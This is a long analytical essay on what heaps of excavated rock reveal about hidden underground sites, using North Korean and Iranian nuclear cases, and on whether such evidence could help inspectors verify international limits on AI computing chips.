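Spreading excavated rock on a road can widen it, and the extra width stays visible longer than the rock's fresh colour. An analyst can measure the width in sharp photographs, but the free Sentinel-2 images used at Pickaxe are much less suitable because each pixel is 10 metres wide, twice the width of a 5-metre road.

The depth of the layer is harder to measure. Even a satellite survey as accurate as the one at Peñasquito could miss a layer as thin as the example's. An analyst would have to multiply the area of fresh rock by an assumed depth. If the assumed depth was 20 centimetres and the real depth was 15, the estimate would be a third too high. A second layer on the same road would add rock without increasing the area. At Punggye-ri, floods can also carry the rock away.

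Traffic also leaves marks, especially in snow. In January 2024, two weeks after a snowfall, the road to Tunnel 3 was clear, but the road to Tunnels 2 and 4 had no recent tracks, according to CSIS's *Recent Activity Observed at Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Facility*. This is good evidence that Tunnel 3 was the one crews were looking after, but it doesn't show what the vehicles carried. CSIS attributed the light traffic further south to routine caretaking. In November 2025 Daily NK, a news site that covers North Korea, found Tunnel 3 still open and the others sealed, with no vehicles or people in sight.

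### Tunnels found years after the digging

Yongbyon is still active. In November 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told its board that North Korea had expanded an older enrichment plant there (Zwirko, 2026, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*). Rumours of underground plants at Yongbyon are decades old. 38 North identified two tunnel complexes in 2019 from entrances and spoil heaps visible in old images (*Underground Areas Identified at the Yongbyon Nuclear Facility*). In 2020 it found another in Bungang, the workers' district next door (*More Underground Facilities Near Yongbyon*).

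| Site | Oldest useful image | Digging | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon, across the river from the 5-megawatt reactor | Heaps already there on 1 April 2002 | Before April 2002 | Heaps much less obvious by 2019 |
| Yongbyon, hillside on the Kuryong River | April 2005, before the first tunnel | First tunnel by April 2006, two more by 2010 | Plants covered the site between 2013 and 2019 |
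| Bungang, low hill in the town | No sign of a tunnel on 1 April 2002 | March 2004 to 2006 | Entrance blocked by September 2014, slope terraced in 2015 |

The riverside hill was green by 2019, and earlier images, taken while it was bare, provide the most evidence. They show a service road joining the hill's three entrances and at least one power line that seems to run to the third. The power line suggests there is electrical equipment inside, but 38 North could not determine its purpose.

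At Bungang, the entrance was 10 metres wide, and crews dug a second opening about 100 metres to the east. The hill rises only 24 metres above its surroundings. 38 North describes the excavation but no spoil heap. A single hall 10 metres wide and 6 metres high between the two openings would have produced 6,000 m³ of rock. Piled in a cone, the rock would have stood about 17 metres high and been conspicuous beside such a low hill. Removing it would have taken only about 650 lorry loads, and a growing town can easily use that much fill.

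By January 2013 the Bungang tunnel showed little sign of use, and in February 2020 the snow at its entrance was undisturbed. 38 North found no link to the nuclear programme and noted that such tunnels are often used for storage or civil defence. The digging took about two years, but 38 North did not publicly identify the tunnel until 14 years after the digging ended.

### Why heaps fade

Weather changes a heap first, as rain washes fine particles off the surface and cuts gullies in the sides. Freshly broken rock slowly takes on the colour of older exposed rock. On steep ground, much of the heap may slide or wash downhill, as at the South Portal.

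Plants take longer, and the time depends heavily on the material. On a Czech coal-mining heap made of clay, planted trees formed a closed canopy after about 10 years and trees that grew on their own after about 20, according to *Flow of CO2 from soil may not correspond with CO2 concentration*. *Plant Communities Rather than Soil Properties Structure Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Fungal Communities* gives 30 years for unplanted ground in the same mining district.

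Tunnel rock in a cold climate can stay bare for much longer. Some heaps that Norwegian hydropower companies built before the 1960s still looked like newly colonised ground in the 1990s, according to *Environmental Restoration in Hydropower Development* (2018). In a comparison of 19 such heaps, the coarseness of the rock explained differences in plant species better than sowing or fertiliser did. Blasted rock should therefore turn green more slowly than finer spoil, unless someone covers it with soil, as at the Padaster valley fill.

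Rydgren, Auestad and colleagues (2020) used plant records from four heaps in the Norwegian mountains to estimate how long full recovery would take (*Assessing restoration success by predicting time to recovery*). They expected most heaps to match their surroundings in plant cover within 50 years, but the soil to take 67 to 111 years. The mix of species could take 115 to 212 years, although a simpler model gave less than 60. A botanist on the ground could therefore recognise a heap long after it had turned green in satellite images. Sown foreign grasses still dominated some heaps after 40 years.

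Toxic material slows the spread of plants further. *Restoration of Vegetation in Relation to Soil Properties of Spoil Heap* describes a heap contaminated with heavy metals, where plants covered 34 per cent of the surface in 1947 and about 80 per cent (5.15 hectares) by 2011.

Judging by these figures, the riverside hill at Yongbyon seems to have turned green rather quickly, since the last tunnels appeared by 2010 and plants covered the site by 2019. 38 North describes the result as camouflage. Deliberate planting is plausible, because nine years is close to the Czech figure for planted trees. However, the hill has a different climate, and the heaps may have been small enough for ordinary undergrowth to hide. New plants can also make a heap look older than it is. At Punggye-ri, workers put bushes on the North Portal heap between 21 and 23 May 2018, just before the journalists arrived.

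Construction can hide a heap of excavated rock faster than plants can. Crews terraced the Bungang hillside in 2015, four years after work began on apartment blocks nearby. Levelling a heap destroys its outline, and a building or field on top gives the ground a new and ordinary use. If the rock stays on the site, comparing old and new height maps could still reveal it, as at Padaster.

### Old images as evidence

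An image taken at the right time can still help date the digging after the heap has faded. At Bungang, images from April 2002 and March 2004 show that digging began in the 23 months between them. For the riverside hill, the range is narrower, at about a year. The first Google Earth image of the complex across from the reactor already shows the heaps, so it gives only the latest possible start date.

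Older military images may fill such gaps. CSIS's *Yongbyon Declassified* used American spy-satellite photographs from December 1962 and June 1963, which show villages and fields where the nuclear centre now stands. An image from July 1964 helps narrow the start of construction to a period of less than 13 months. The photographs show details as small as about 2.7 metres, and later American satellites did better. A heap the size of the one at the North Portal would be visible if a photograph of the right place and year exists.

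Images taken before a site changed can also have legal consequences. In 1992 North Korea covered a suspected nuclear waste site at Yongbyon with soil and denied that it was nuclear. The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea's Nuclear Project Is Seen as Threat* quotes a US official who said the covered site had "grass, and trees, and bushes." But 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) reports that the IAEA had obtained satellite images from before the burial, which showed a structure like other radioactive waste stores.

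The IAEA asked to inspect the waste site and a nearby building, partly because North Korea could not explain gaps in its account of its plutonium. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's board found that the country had broken its safeguards agreement. The images helped inspectors decide where to look, but they could not replace samples from inside. Farmers sometimes used the land afterwards, and in March 2023 new digging began to expose the old structure. 38 North feared that North Korea would demolish or build over it before any inspector got in.

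Archives of free satellite images can help when sharp ones are scarce. *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data* (2025) describes a statistical method for finding when and where a small part of a scene changes. Its test case used Sentinel-2 images of the underground site near Natanz from December 2019 to July 2024, when relatively few sharp images clearly showed the construction. An analyst can use the method to date new work on the surface, then search for a sharper photograph from around then.

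### Old mine heaps in the United States

Many American heaps are far older than the ones at Yongbyon and still easy to find. As of October, the US Geological Survey's *National Mine Waste Inventory* (2026) database covers 23 states and includes waste heaps and tailings (the ground-up rock left after ore processing) of about 2,000 m² or more. Survey staff take outlines from sources published since 1905, compare them with current images and elevation maps, and update any that have changed.

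The survey also gives a rough volume for every heap. The software described in *Geospatial tool for mine waste volume calculations from remote sensing source code* (Jones, Smith and colleagues, 2026) needs only an outline and elevation data. The inventory's method uses the area and the lowest and highest points of the ground, so it does not need a map from before the mine opened. USGS warns that the results may differ from older published volumes because the heaps may have changed since.

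The North Portal heap covered about 3,000 m², so it would have just met the inventory's minimum area of 2,000 m². A cone made from the hypothetical hall's rock would cover fifteen times that minimum. A cone covering 2,000 m² holds about 12,700 m³ of loose rock, the amount produced by excavating about 8,400 m³, so the heap from a smaller excavation could fall below the minimum.

The American heaps have lasted partly because mining companies usually had no reason to hide them and often left when the ore ran out. People also recorded them while they were easy to recognise. USGS staff compiled *Prospect- and Mine-Related Features* (2016) by copying the symbols for dumps, tailings and mine entrances from the survey's old topographic maps. But the inventory can't show what share of all heaps survives, because it would omit any heap removed before it was mapped.

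Coblentz and Pabian found no detailed geological maps of the Punggye-ri test site, based on ground surveys, that were available outside North Korea. Japanese maps from the 1920s and 1930s stop 12 kilometres short of the site.

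## Kumchang-ri and Fordow: digging that was seen while its purpose was not

In 1998 some American intelligence analysts believed that North Korea was hiding a nuclear reactor inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri (also written Kumchang-ni or Geumchang-ri). A US team walked through the tunnels the next year and found bare rock. At Fordow in Iran, an analyst who studied early images of a heap and two tunnel entrances thought the tunnels had probably served an ordinary military purpose, but documents published later indicate that Iran was already planning a uranium enrichment plant there. Analysts cannot determine a tunnel's purpose from a heap of excavated rock, nor can they settle the depth of the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain that way.

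### Why Kumchang-ri looked suspicious

In the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea promised to freeze its reactors at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. Building another reactor of the Yongbyon type, which is well suited to making plutonium, would have violated the deal.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* traces the suspicion to satellite photographs from 1989, which showed pipelines and tunnels under construction. Analysts became more suspicious when they learned that the military crew that had built Yongbyon was also working there. Some judged from the vast amount of excavated soil that the site could hold a reactor, a reprocessing plant (which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel) or both. They thought the dams and the pipeline would supply cooling water.

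The Federation of American Scientists page *Kumchangni* repeats South Korean reports of a 400,000 m³ facility that could hold a 200-megawatt reactor. That is four-fifths the volume of the hypothetical 500,000 m³ hall. The page does not explain how the figure was reached or whether it refers to solid or loose rock. In October 1998 a South Korean opposition politician predicted that the site would produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

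Large heaps of excavated rock were not unusual in North Korea. Kenneth Quinones, a former US diplomat who had made thirteen trips there, describes several in *North Korea's Underground Construction* (Quinones, 1998). At the mountain resort of Myohyang-san, thousands of workers had left huge piles of crushed granite while digging an exhibition hall for gifts to Kim Jong Il. At Yongbyon in 1995 and 1996, he heard explosions inside a mountain and watched piles of rock grow across the river from the American team packing the reactor's used fuel. He concluded that soldiers were blasting shelters for anti-aircraft guns, ammunition and troops.

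Those piles are probably the ones 38 North found across the river from the 5-megawatt reactor in an April 2002 image. If so, Quinones's account shows that crews were digging there at least six years before the earliest image 38 North used.

The New York Times had put the suspected site 25 miles northeast of Yongbyon. Quinones had flown over that area by helicopter in 1997 and recalled nothing unusual, but it was the wrong district, because Kumchang-ri is northwest of Yongbyon. Jacob Bogle, who studies satellite images of North Korea, gives coordinates that put the two sites about 63 kilometres apart.

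Expectations also influenced how analysts read the evidence. In 1994 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, told Congress that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever agreements it signed. In *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2019), Froscher, a former CIA analyst, thinks this conviction probably contributed to the agency's 1998 judgment that Kumchang-ri was a copy of the plutonium plants at Yongbyon. Froscher adds that not all other intelligence agencies agreed.

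The agency may have had more than pictures. In *Discussion of NAPSNet Forum #21* (Kim, Cleveland and Wit, 1998), Joel Wit, who had been in charge of implementing the Agreed Framework at the State Department, warned against assuming it had only pictures. But he was on leave and had seen no classified information for six months. If there was other evidence, it has not become public, and the visit did not confirm it.

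### The price of a visit

North Korea first insisted that the site was for storing food, according to NTI, and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* reports that North Korea later asked for a million tons of food. The United States refused to pay for access, but it was under pressure to get in because members of Congress were threatening to stop paying for the fuel oil.

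The United States and North Korea reached a deal on 16 March 1999, after four rounds of talks. North Korea would admit a US team in May and allow further visits. In the joint statement, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site* (1999), the United States promised only an unspecified "step" in return, which turned out to be a project to help North Korea grow potatoes.

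The United States still gave North Korea food. Some newspapers reported a confidential document promising 500,000 tons. The United States announced 100,000 tons six days after the deal and another 400,000 on 17 May, the day before the team's trip began. The total matches the reported promise, which lends the reports some support. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* puts American food aid for the year at 600,000 tons, and NTI values that at about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first demanded.

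Froscher describes the 400,000 tons of food as given in exchange for the inspection, while the US government insisted that its food aid was purely humanitarian. The United States had also given 500,000 tons in 1998, before there was any deal, so some of the 1999 food would probably have come anyway. Nobody can say how much was given for the visit.

### Two days underground

The fourteen-member team included technical experts. The agreement allowed them to measure and film every underground area of the main complex and to photograph certain buildings outside. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the State Department's account. After a tour with the local official in charge, the Americans spent two days underground and crossed the complex several times, choosing their own routes and pace. They saw no sign that North Korea was concealing any part of it.

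Crews had almost finished digging, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, and nothing suggested that anyone had ever installed equipment. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. Its size and layout were unsuitable for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon and poorly suited to reprocessing. The department added that such a large space could support a nuclear plant in future after substantial changes. Froscher's summary, that the site was unsuitable for either purpose, leaves out this possibility.

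The published conclusions give no dimensions for the tunnels. Bogle's *Bunker Busting North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2025) gives their length as 6 miles (9.7 km). If the rumoured 400,000 m³ was the volume of solid rock, their average cross-section was about 41 m², smaller than the tunnel openings at Pickaxe Mountain. A heap of the reported size could therefore have come from a long network of corridors with no room tall enough for a reactor.

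A second team visited in May 2000. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that the team found the tunnels unfinished, empty and unchanged, and that North Korea cooperated fully.

Sceptics suspected that North Korea had moved equipment out before the first visit, because satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, replied that construction was not far enough along for such equipment to have arrived. The bare rock supports his account, because a working reactor would have needed foundations, shielding and pipes, and removing them would have left marks. But the visit could not rule out the removal of machinery that was still in crates, which would have left no trace.

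Critics also pointed out that North Korea could convert the tunnels later. Wit had foreseen this in October 1998. Press reports suggested the site would take five to eight years to complete, so an early visit would show only "a big hole in the ground". Wit therefore wanted the right to return at least once a year. The agreement provided for repeat visits, but the known ones ended in 2000, and the Agreed Framework collapsed in the winter of 2002–2003.

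There could also have been a sealed room that the team never entered. Comparing the volume of the measured tunnels with the heap outside could have revealed a very large room, although the State Department's account does not mention spoil. If the heap held 600,000 m³ of loose rock, swell factors between 1.3 and 1.8 would give a void of 333,000 to 462,000 m³. A sealed hall of 50,000 m³ could easily have gone unnoticed within that range.

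### What analysts have said since

Bogle found Kumchang-ri maintained but quiet in August 2025, with few vehicles, little housing and no obvious sign of the large power supply that a uranium enrichment plant needs. Bogle writes that the American visitors thought the layout might not suit enrichment either, but the conclusions that FAS reproduces cover only reactors and reprocessing, and may not apply to enrichment.

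NTI also cites a defector's claim that the tunnels release exhaust fumes from an underground uranium mill about 30 kilometres away. Even a duct 2 metres wide and high would require digging out 120,000 m³ of rock over that distance, for no obvious benefit, and Bogle sees no ventilation shafts at the site. The testimony comes from a Chinese debriefing later translated into Korean, and NTI calls the man a general in one place in its footnotes and a major in another. Human sources can reveal a tunnel's purpose, but this testimony is weak evidence.

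In February 2026, Albright and Faragasso, in *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, identified a probable test site for the explosives used in nuclear weapons, a kilometre from the tunnels. They had searched the area because several North Asian officials had told their institute that such a site existed. The site's bunker already appears in an image from 2010, and they stress that it is separate from the tunnels. The finding makes a military nuclear interest in the district more plausible, but it does not contradict what the Americans saw underground in 1999 and 2000.

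### Fordow's first entrances

Iran told the IAEA about Fordow on 21 September 2009, four days before the American, French and British leaders publicly revealed it. Inspectors visited in late October and found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, none of which had arrived, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009).

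Iran said Fordow had begun as one of several shelters for organisations that might come under attack. It said its atomic energy organisation had received the shelter in the second half of 2007 and only then started building the enrichment plant.

The early images seemed to fit the first part of this story. *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed* (Brannan, 2009) describes two covered tunnel entrances and a pile of spoil in June 2004, and almost no progress by March 2005. By January 2009 there was far more digging. Brannan, who worked for the Institute for Science and International Security, inferred that the site had been one of the military's many tunnels and that the atomic energy organisation had probably chosen it for centrifuges sometime after March 2005. *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (Global Issues, 2009) quotes Brannan as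 saying Iran's military had "hundreds" of such tunnels.

Brannan did not accept Iran's date for the plant. In the satellite images discussed in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009), the site looks inactive on 10 June 2006 but is full of construction materials a year later, so work must have resumed before the second half of 2007. The images could not show when the shelter had become an enrichment plant, so Brannan asked for documents that did.

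The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* cites a diplomatic source for another Iranian argument. Iranian officials said they had changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade, or linked group, to fit the tunnel, and that this showed the tunnel was not dug for enrichment. The IAEA's figures do suggest a change, since about 3,000 centrifuges in sixteen cascades would be nearly 190 in each, compared with 164 at Natanz. But this is weak evidence for Iran's account, because engineers may change a design after digging begins even if the plant's purpose stays the same.

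### The plan in the archive

In early 2018 Israel seized a large collection of documents from Iran's past nuclear weapons programme. Albright, Pabian and Stricker, in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, found a photograph of the site's support buildings among them and dated it to 2004 or earlier. Tunnel diagrams in the archive match the entrances in satellite images. The documents describe a plant, begun as early as 2002, that would enrich uranium from 3 per cent to above 90 per cent, enough for one or two weapons a year.

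| Period | Visible from above | Iran's programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | First construction | Plan for a military enrichment plant; weapons programme scaled back in 2003 |
| June 2004 to June 2006 | Two entrances and a heap, hardly changing | Site passes to the atomic energy organisation at some point after 2003 |
| June 2006 to June 2007 | Construction resumes | Design work began in 2006, according to foreign governments |
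| Second half of 2007 | Construction continues | Plant begins, according to Iran |
| January 2009 | Much more excavation | Plant still undeclared |

The evidence now favours the earlier date for the enrichment plan. Albright and colleagues published their findings in 2019 through the institute that had suggested ten years earlier that the tunnel was repurposed. Brannan was right that the tunnel was military and that work had stalled, but this could have happened either at an ordinary shelter or at a secret plant whose programme Iran had just scaled back. The archive needs careful checking because Iran's adversary supplied it, but the dated photograph and the early construction are consistent with it.

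It is less certain that Iran still meant to produce weapon-grade uranium at Fordow in 2009. The archive has nothing on the plant after 2003, and Iran denies ever planning to do so. Part of the evidence for this intention is a small amount of digging that inspectors saw inside. In one hall, workers were stripping out pipes and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades.

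Natural uranium needs large feed containers, which would not fit in the existing space. Highly enriched uranium must go into small containers to prevent an accidental chain reaction. Several inspectors therefore suspected that Iran had designed the hall for enriched uranium and was hurriedly converting it. Albright and colleagues find this convincing but acknowledge that some evidence contradicts it and not everyone agrees. The rock removed was probably a tiny fraction of the total, and its significance was clear only to someone who knew which room it came from.

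### What size and age can show

At Kumchang-ri, analysts treated room for a reactor as evidence of a reactor. A large volume means only that a reactor might fit, and many harmless tunnels are also large. In a hypothetical country with 300 underground sites, three of them nuclear, the probability that any given site is nuclear is 1 per cent. If all three and a third of the others have large heaps of excavated rock, finding such a heap raises that probability to only about 3 per cent (3 in 102). Dams or a particular construction crew would raise the probability further only if they are rarer at harmless sites than at nuclear ones.

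Treating the age of the Fordow tunnel as evidence against enrichment was a mistake, because in 2009 outsiders did not know when Iran had begun planning the plant. Even a tunnel dug for another purpose can be converted later, as the Lefdal mine was when it became a data center. Old halls therefore need checking as much as new ones, whatever inspection rights an AI agreement provides.

A month before the first visit to Kumchang-ri, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reported that satellites and aircraft can help find underground sites and watch the activity above them, but do not readily show what the sites are for (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999, *Characterization of Underground Facilities*). JASON recommended combining many kinds of evidence, including human sources, and listed power lines, vibrations from machinery and escaping chemicals among the promising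 signs. It estimated that a sensor has to be within about 100 metres of a power line to measure its current, so somebody would have to get close to the site.

Spoil can still help analysts study a site once other evidence has identified it. After the US bombed Fordow in 2025, General Dan Caine said an officer had studied the site for more than fifteen years (DTRA, *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members*, 2025). The officer examined the "discard material" along with the geology, building supplies, ventilation shafts and equipment going in and out. But that work began in 2009 with a briefing that included highly classified intelligence. Caine said the officer and a colleague knew the site's purpose from the first days, whereas the US government said publicly in September 2009 that it did not know whether Iran intended to make weapon-grade uranium there.

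At Kumchang-ri, a team with access to the site could see that the tunnels were empty, which answered the immediate question. Access to Fordow let inspectors confirm the design that several governments had already described to the IAEA, but not determine why Iran had started digging in 2002. In November 2009 the agency asked for the original drawings and interviews with the designers. Outsiders saw the tunnel diagrams from Iran's nuclear archive only after Israel seized them in 2018.

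## What excavated rock could tell inspectors about a buried AI facility

Analysts were looking for a reactor at Kumchang-ri and for centrifuges at Fordow. Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement would be looking for racks of computer chips, which need less space and can run in almost any dry room with power and cooling.

Most proposals for limiting AI by treaty depend on controlling these chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It would also forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If chips run at 40 per cent of that speed, 16 of them need about five years to reach the training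 limit, but 10,000 need only about three days. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could therefore break the agreement many times a year.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider finding undeclared chips the part of such an agreement most likely to fail. They report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. After further tracing, perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be, and the large data centres that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15 per cent of the chips.

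### Underground sites in the proposals

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could secretly train AI on the seabed with 100,000 H100-equivalents. They found it possible but unattractive, mainly because repairs would be difficult. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Partly because technicians can walk into a cavern to fix such faults, Teague and colleagues judge that underground sites, and data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings, are likelier ways to evade an agreement than underwater sites. They note that underground construction could pass for civil works or mining, but do not examine where the rock would go.

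Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them. The main clue is the cooling equipment. One image classifier they cite recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. They think nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

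The detection measures they collected from eight earlier proposals range from satellites and electricity monitoring to whistleblowers and checks on where AI researchers work. Spoil has no category of its own. It could come under satellite images, but their analysis of those images concerns cooling equipment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) likewise concentrates on heat, electricity use and customs data.

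Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss underground construction only briefly in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They write that geophysical methods for detecting it already exist but may not distinguish a data centre from other underground works. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because a developer could split the training among clusters of about 5,000 chips, with each cluster drawing only about 6 megawatts.

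*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists satellite imaging followed by inspections of suspect sites as a supplementary measure, because well-hidden data centres could escape detection. It adds that building underground would probably cost more and involve more accomplices, any of whom might reveal the site. Those accomplices would include tunnelling crews and lorry drivers.

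Spoil thus hardly figures in this literature. The neglect is partly justified, because a fairly small hall can hold a great deal of computing.

### How much rock a 10-megawatt site produces

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and fit into roughly 2,000 m². Other figures support the power estimate. Scher and Thiergart's number for 100,000 H100s equals 13 megawatts per 10,000. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* lists a real site with 20,000 H100-equivalents and 16 megawatts for the computers alone, or 8 megawatts per 10,000.

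The table is based on a hall 6 metres high, with the floor area scaled up for the larger site. The other assumptions are the same as in the 500,000 m³ example.

| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 500,000 m³ example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-place volume of the hall | 12,000 m³ | 120,000 m³ | 500,000 m³ |
| Mass of rock | 32,400 t | 324,000 t | 1.35 million t |
| Lorry loads | about 1,300 | about 13,000 | 54,000 |
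| Haulage at 108 loads a day | 12 days | 120 days | 500 days |
| Height of a conical heap | 21 m | 46 m | 74 m |
| Ground covered by the heap | 0.25 ha | 1.2 ha | 3 ha |

The hall for the 10-megawatt site yields 2.4 per cent as much rock as the 500,000 m³ example. The heap of rock would cover about 25 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, so an analyst could see it. But the analyst would have little reason to single it out, because an underground car park for about 150 cars produces a similar amount of spoil.

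Records from a large tunnel could not rule out a hall of this size either. The builders of the Ceneri tunnel excavated about 1.1 million tonnes more rock than they had expected, as much as 34 such halls would produce. Even for the hall for 100,000 H100-equivalents, lorries could remove the rock in only seven weeks at the average rate planned for the Sha Tin caverns.

These figures cover only the hall, but a real site also needs access and plant rooms. A 1-kilometre tunnel with a cross-section of 48 m², the largest that would fit the entrances at Pickaxe Mountain, yields 48,000 m³ of rock, four times as much as the hall. The size of the heap would then depend mostly on the length of the tunnel. A data centre in an existing mine might need no new hall or tunnel and could leave no fresh heap.

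A large heap is also a poor guide to computing capacity. The hall in the 500,000 m³ example has 25,000 m² of floor and is 20 metres high, so it could hold about 125,000 H100-equivalents on one level or about 375,000 on three. Denser racks would raise both numbers. The hall could also be used for something other than computing, such as a sewage works. Inspectors could never use spoil to enforce the limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites, because that many chips fit into one or two racks.

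### Before and after an agreement starts

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory onwards, the search for hidden chips matters mainly at the start, because no more can reach hidden sites later. When the agreement begins, the builders of those sites would already have removed the excavated rock, so inspectors would have to look for it in old images and records.

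Teague and colleagues describe a similar problem at sea, where a cable laid before monitoring begins would leave nothing distinctive for satellites to find. Past excavation is somewhat easier to trace, as at Yongbyon, if a satellite photographed the rock pile in time.

Analysts can date the start of construction much more closely with recent archives of satellite images than with older ones. Defense One (2021) reports that Stanford analysts, including Allison Puccioni, used software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images of the new construction near Natanz. They dated its start to between 30 August and 14 September 2020 and found nine times as many vehicles there over the next three months. For the tunnel at Bungang in North Korea, the available images had narrowed the start only to a 23-month period. However, the Stanford analysts already knew where to look. Searching a whole country for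 an unknown site would take far more images and produce many more candidates.

Digging that starts after the agreement is easier to monitor. A state that had hidden some chips might later dig a new hall for them, and inspectors could watch for the excavation as it happened. An elevation map made close to the agreement's starting date would help, because inspectors could then ignore every older heap and valley fill. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments start identifying public and non-public data centres now and pay for trial verification projects using satellite data. An elevation map would fit well into that work.

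Such a map would not help with halls that were already empty when the agreement began, so inspectors would need a separate list of large existing mines, tunnels and caverns, and would have to visit some of them.

### From a heap to a site visit

A heap of excavated rock can give inspectors grounds to ask a question, but it cannot prove that anyone has broken an AI agreement. Nuclear inspectors already use satellite images to detect changes at nuclear facilities and plan inspections (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021). States can collect such images without anyone's permission. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the first few American–Soviet arms treaties relied entirely on monitoring from a distance.

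Governments could make the questions easier to answer by agreeing to declare new excavations above a certain size. A declaration might give the purpose, the planned volume, the type of rock and its destination. If an AI agreement applied Hong Kong's 50,000 m³ threshold for management plans to in-place volume, the 12,000 m³ hall would fall below it on its own but exceed it with a kilometre of access tunnel. A threshold of 10,000 m³ would cover the hall even without the tunnel, but it would also cover a great many basements and car parks.

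Inspectors could then check some declared sites by weighing the rock that leaves them. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspectors to monitor the gates of former missile plants and weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile. At a tunnel portal, inspectors could use a weighbridge to measure the rock in tonnes, without needing a swell factor. If the rock left by conveyor, they would need a scale on the belt.

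Baker and colleagues suggest applying another nuclear practice to declared AI data centres, in which inspectors visit a facility during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. If the data centre were underground, inspectors could also compare the volume of its rooms with the amount of rock weighed, as they could in a mine, and look for more rooms if there was a large surplus of rock.

The easiest response to a heap that matches no declaration is to ask the government to explain it. The government could reply with a building permit, the contractor's name and delivery records for the rock. Inspectors should still compare these documents with images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between company announcements and satellite images of data centres in Ajman and Memphis.

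Inspectors could also search the surrounding area for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses to identify AI data centres. A 10-megawatt site has to get rid of as much heat underground as it would on the surface, so a power line and cooling pipes near an unexplained heap of rock would be much stronger evidence of a buried facility than the heap alone.

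If doubts remained, the inspectors could ask to go inside. Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections as a way to locate chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists both inspections and international search warrants as ways to uncover secret projects. A visit could establish only what the hall contained that day, so if it was empty, as at Kumchang-ri, the inspectors would need the right to return.

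### The cost of false alarms

Cities dig metro lines, power companies dig hydroelectric tunnels, and armies dig shelters, so almost every heap of rock that inspectors asked about would have nothing to do with AI. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that satellites detect 1,000 ordinary new excavations in one year, and that somebody is also digging a hall for a hidden data centre. Each screening step has an 80 per cent chance of keeping that hall on the list.

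| Step | Ordinary excavations left | Chance that the hidden hall is still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts notice the digging | 1,000 | 80% |
| They find no matching permit or known project | 50 | 64% |
| The government's explanation does not convince them | 10 | 51% |

Visiting every site left at the end would take ten or eleven inspections and give an even chance of finding the hall. Visiting every site that lacks a matching permit would raise the chance to 64 per cent but take about 50 inspections. Each inspection could cause a diplomatic dispute, especially at a military site. Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to object to inspectors in their data centres, and would allow less intrusive methods there. A government would probably be at least as reluctant to list its bunkers.

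Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than monitoring all data centres, because AI accounted for less than a fifth of data-centre power in 2024 and inspectors would spend most of their effort on sites without AI chips. The same argument applies to a general search for excavations. Far fewer than a fifth of tunnels contain AI chips, so looking for excavated rock would be a poor main method of finding buried AI facilities.

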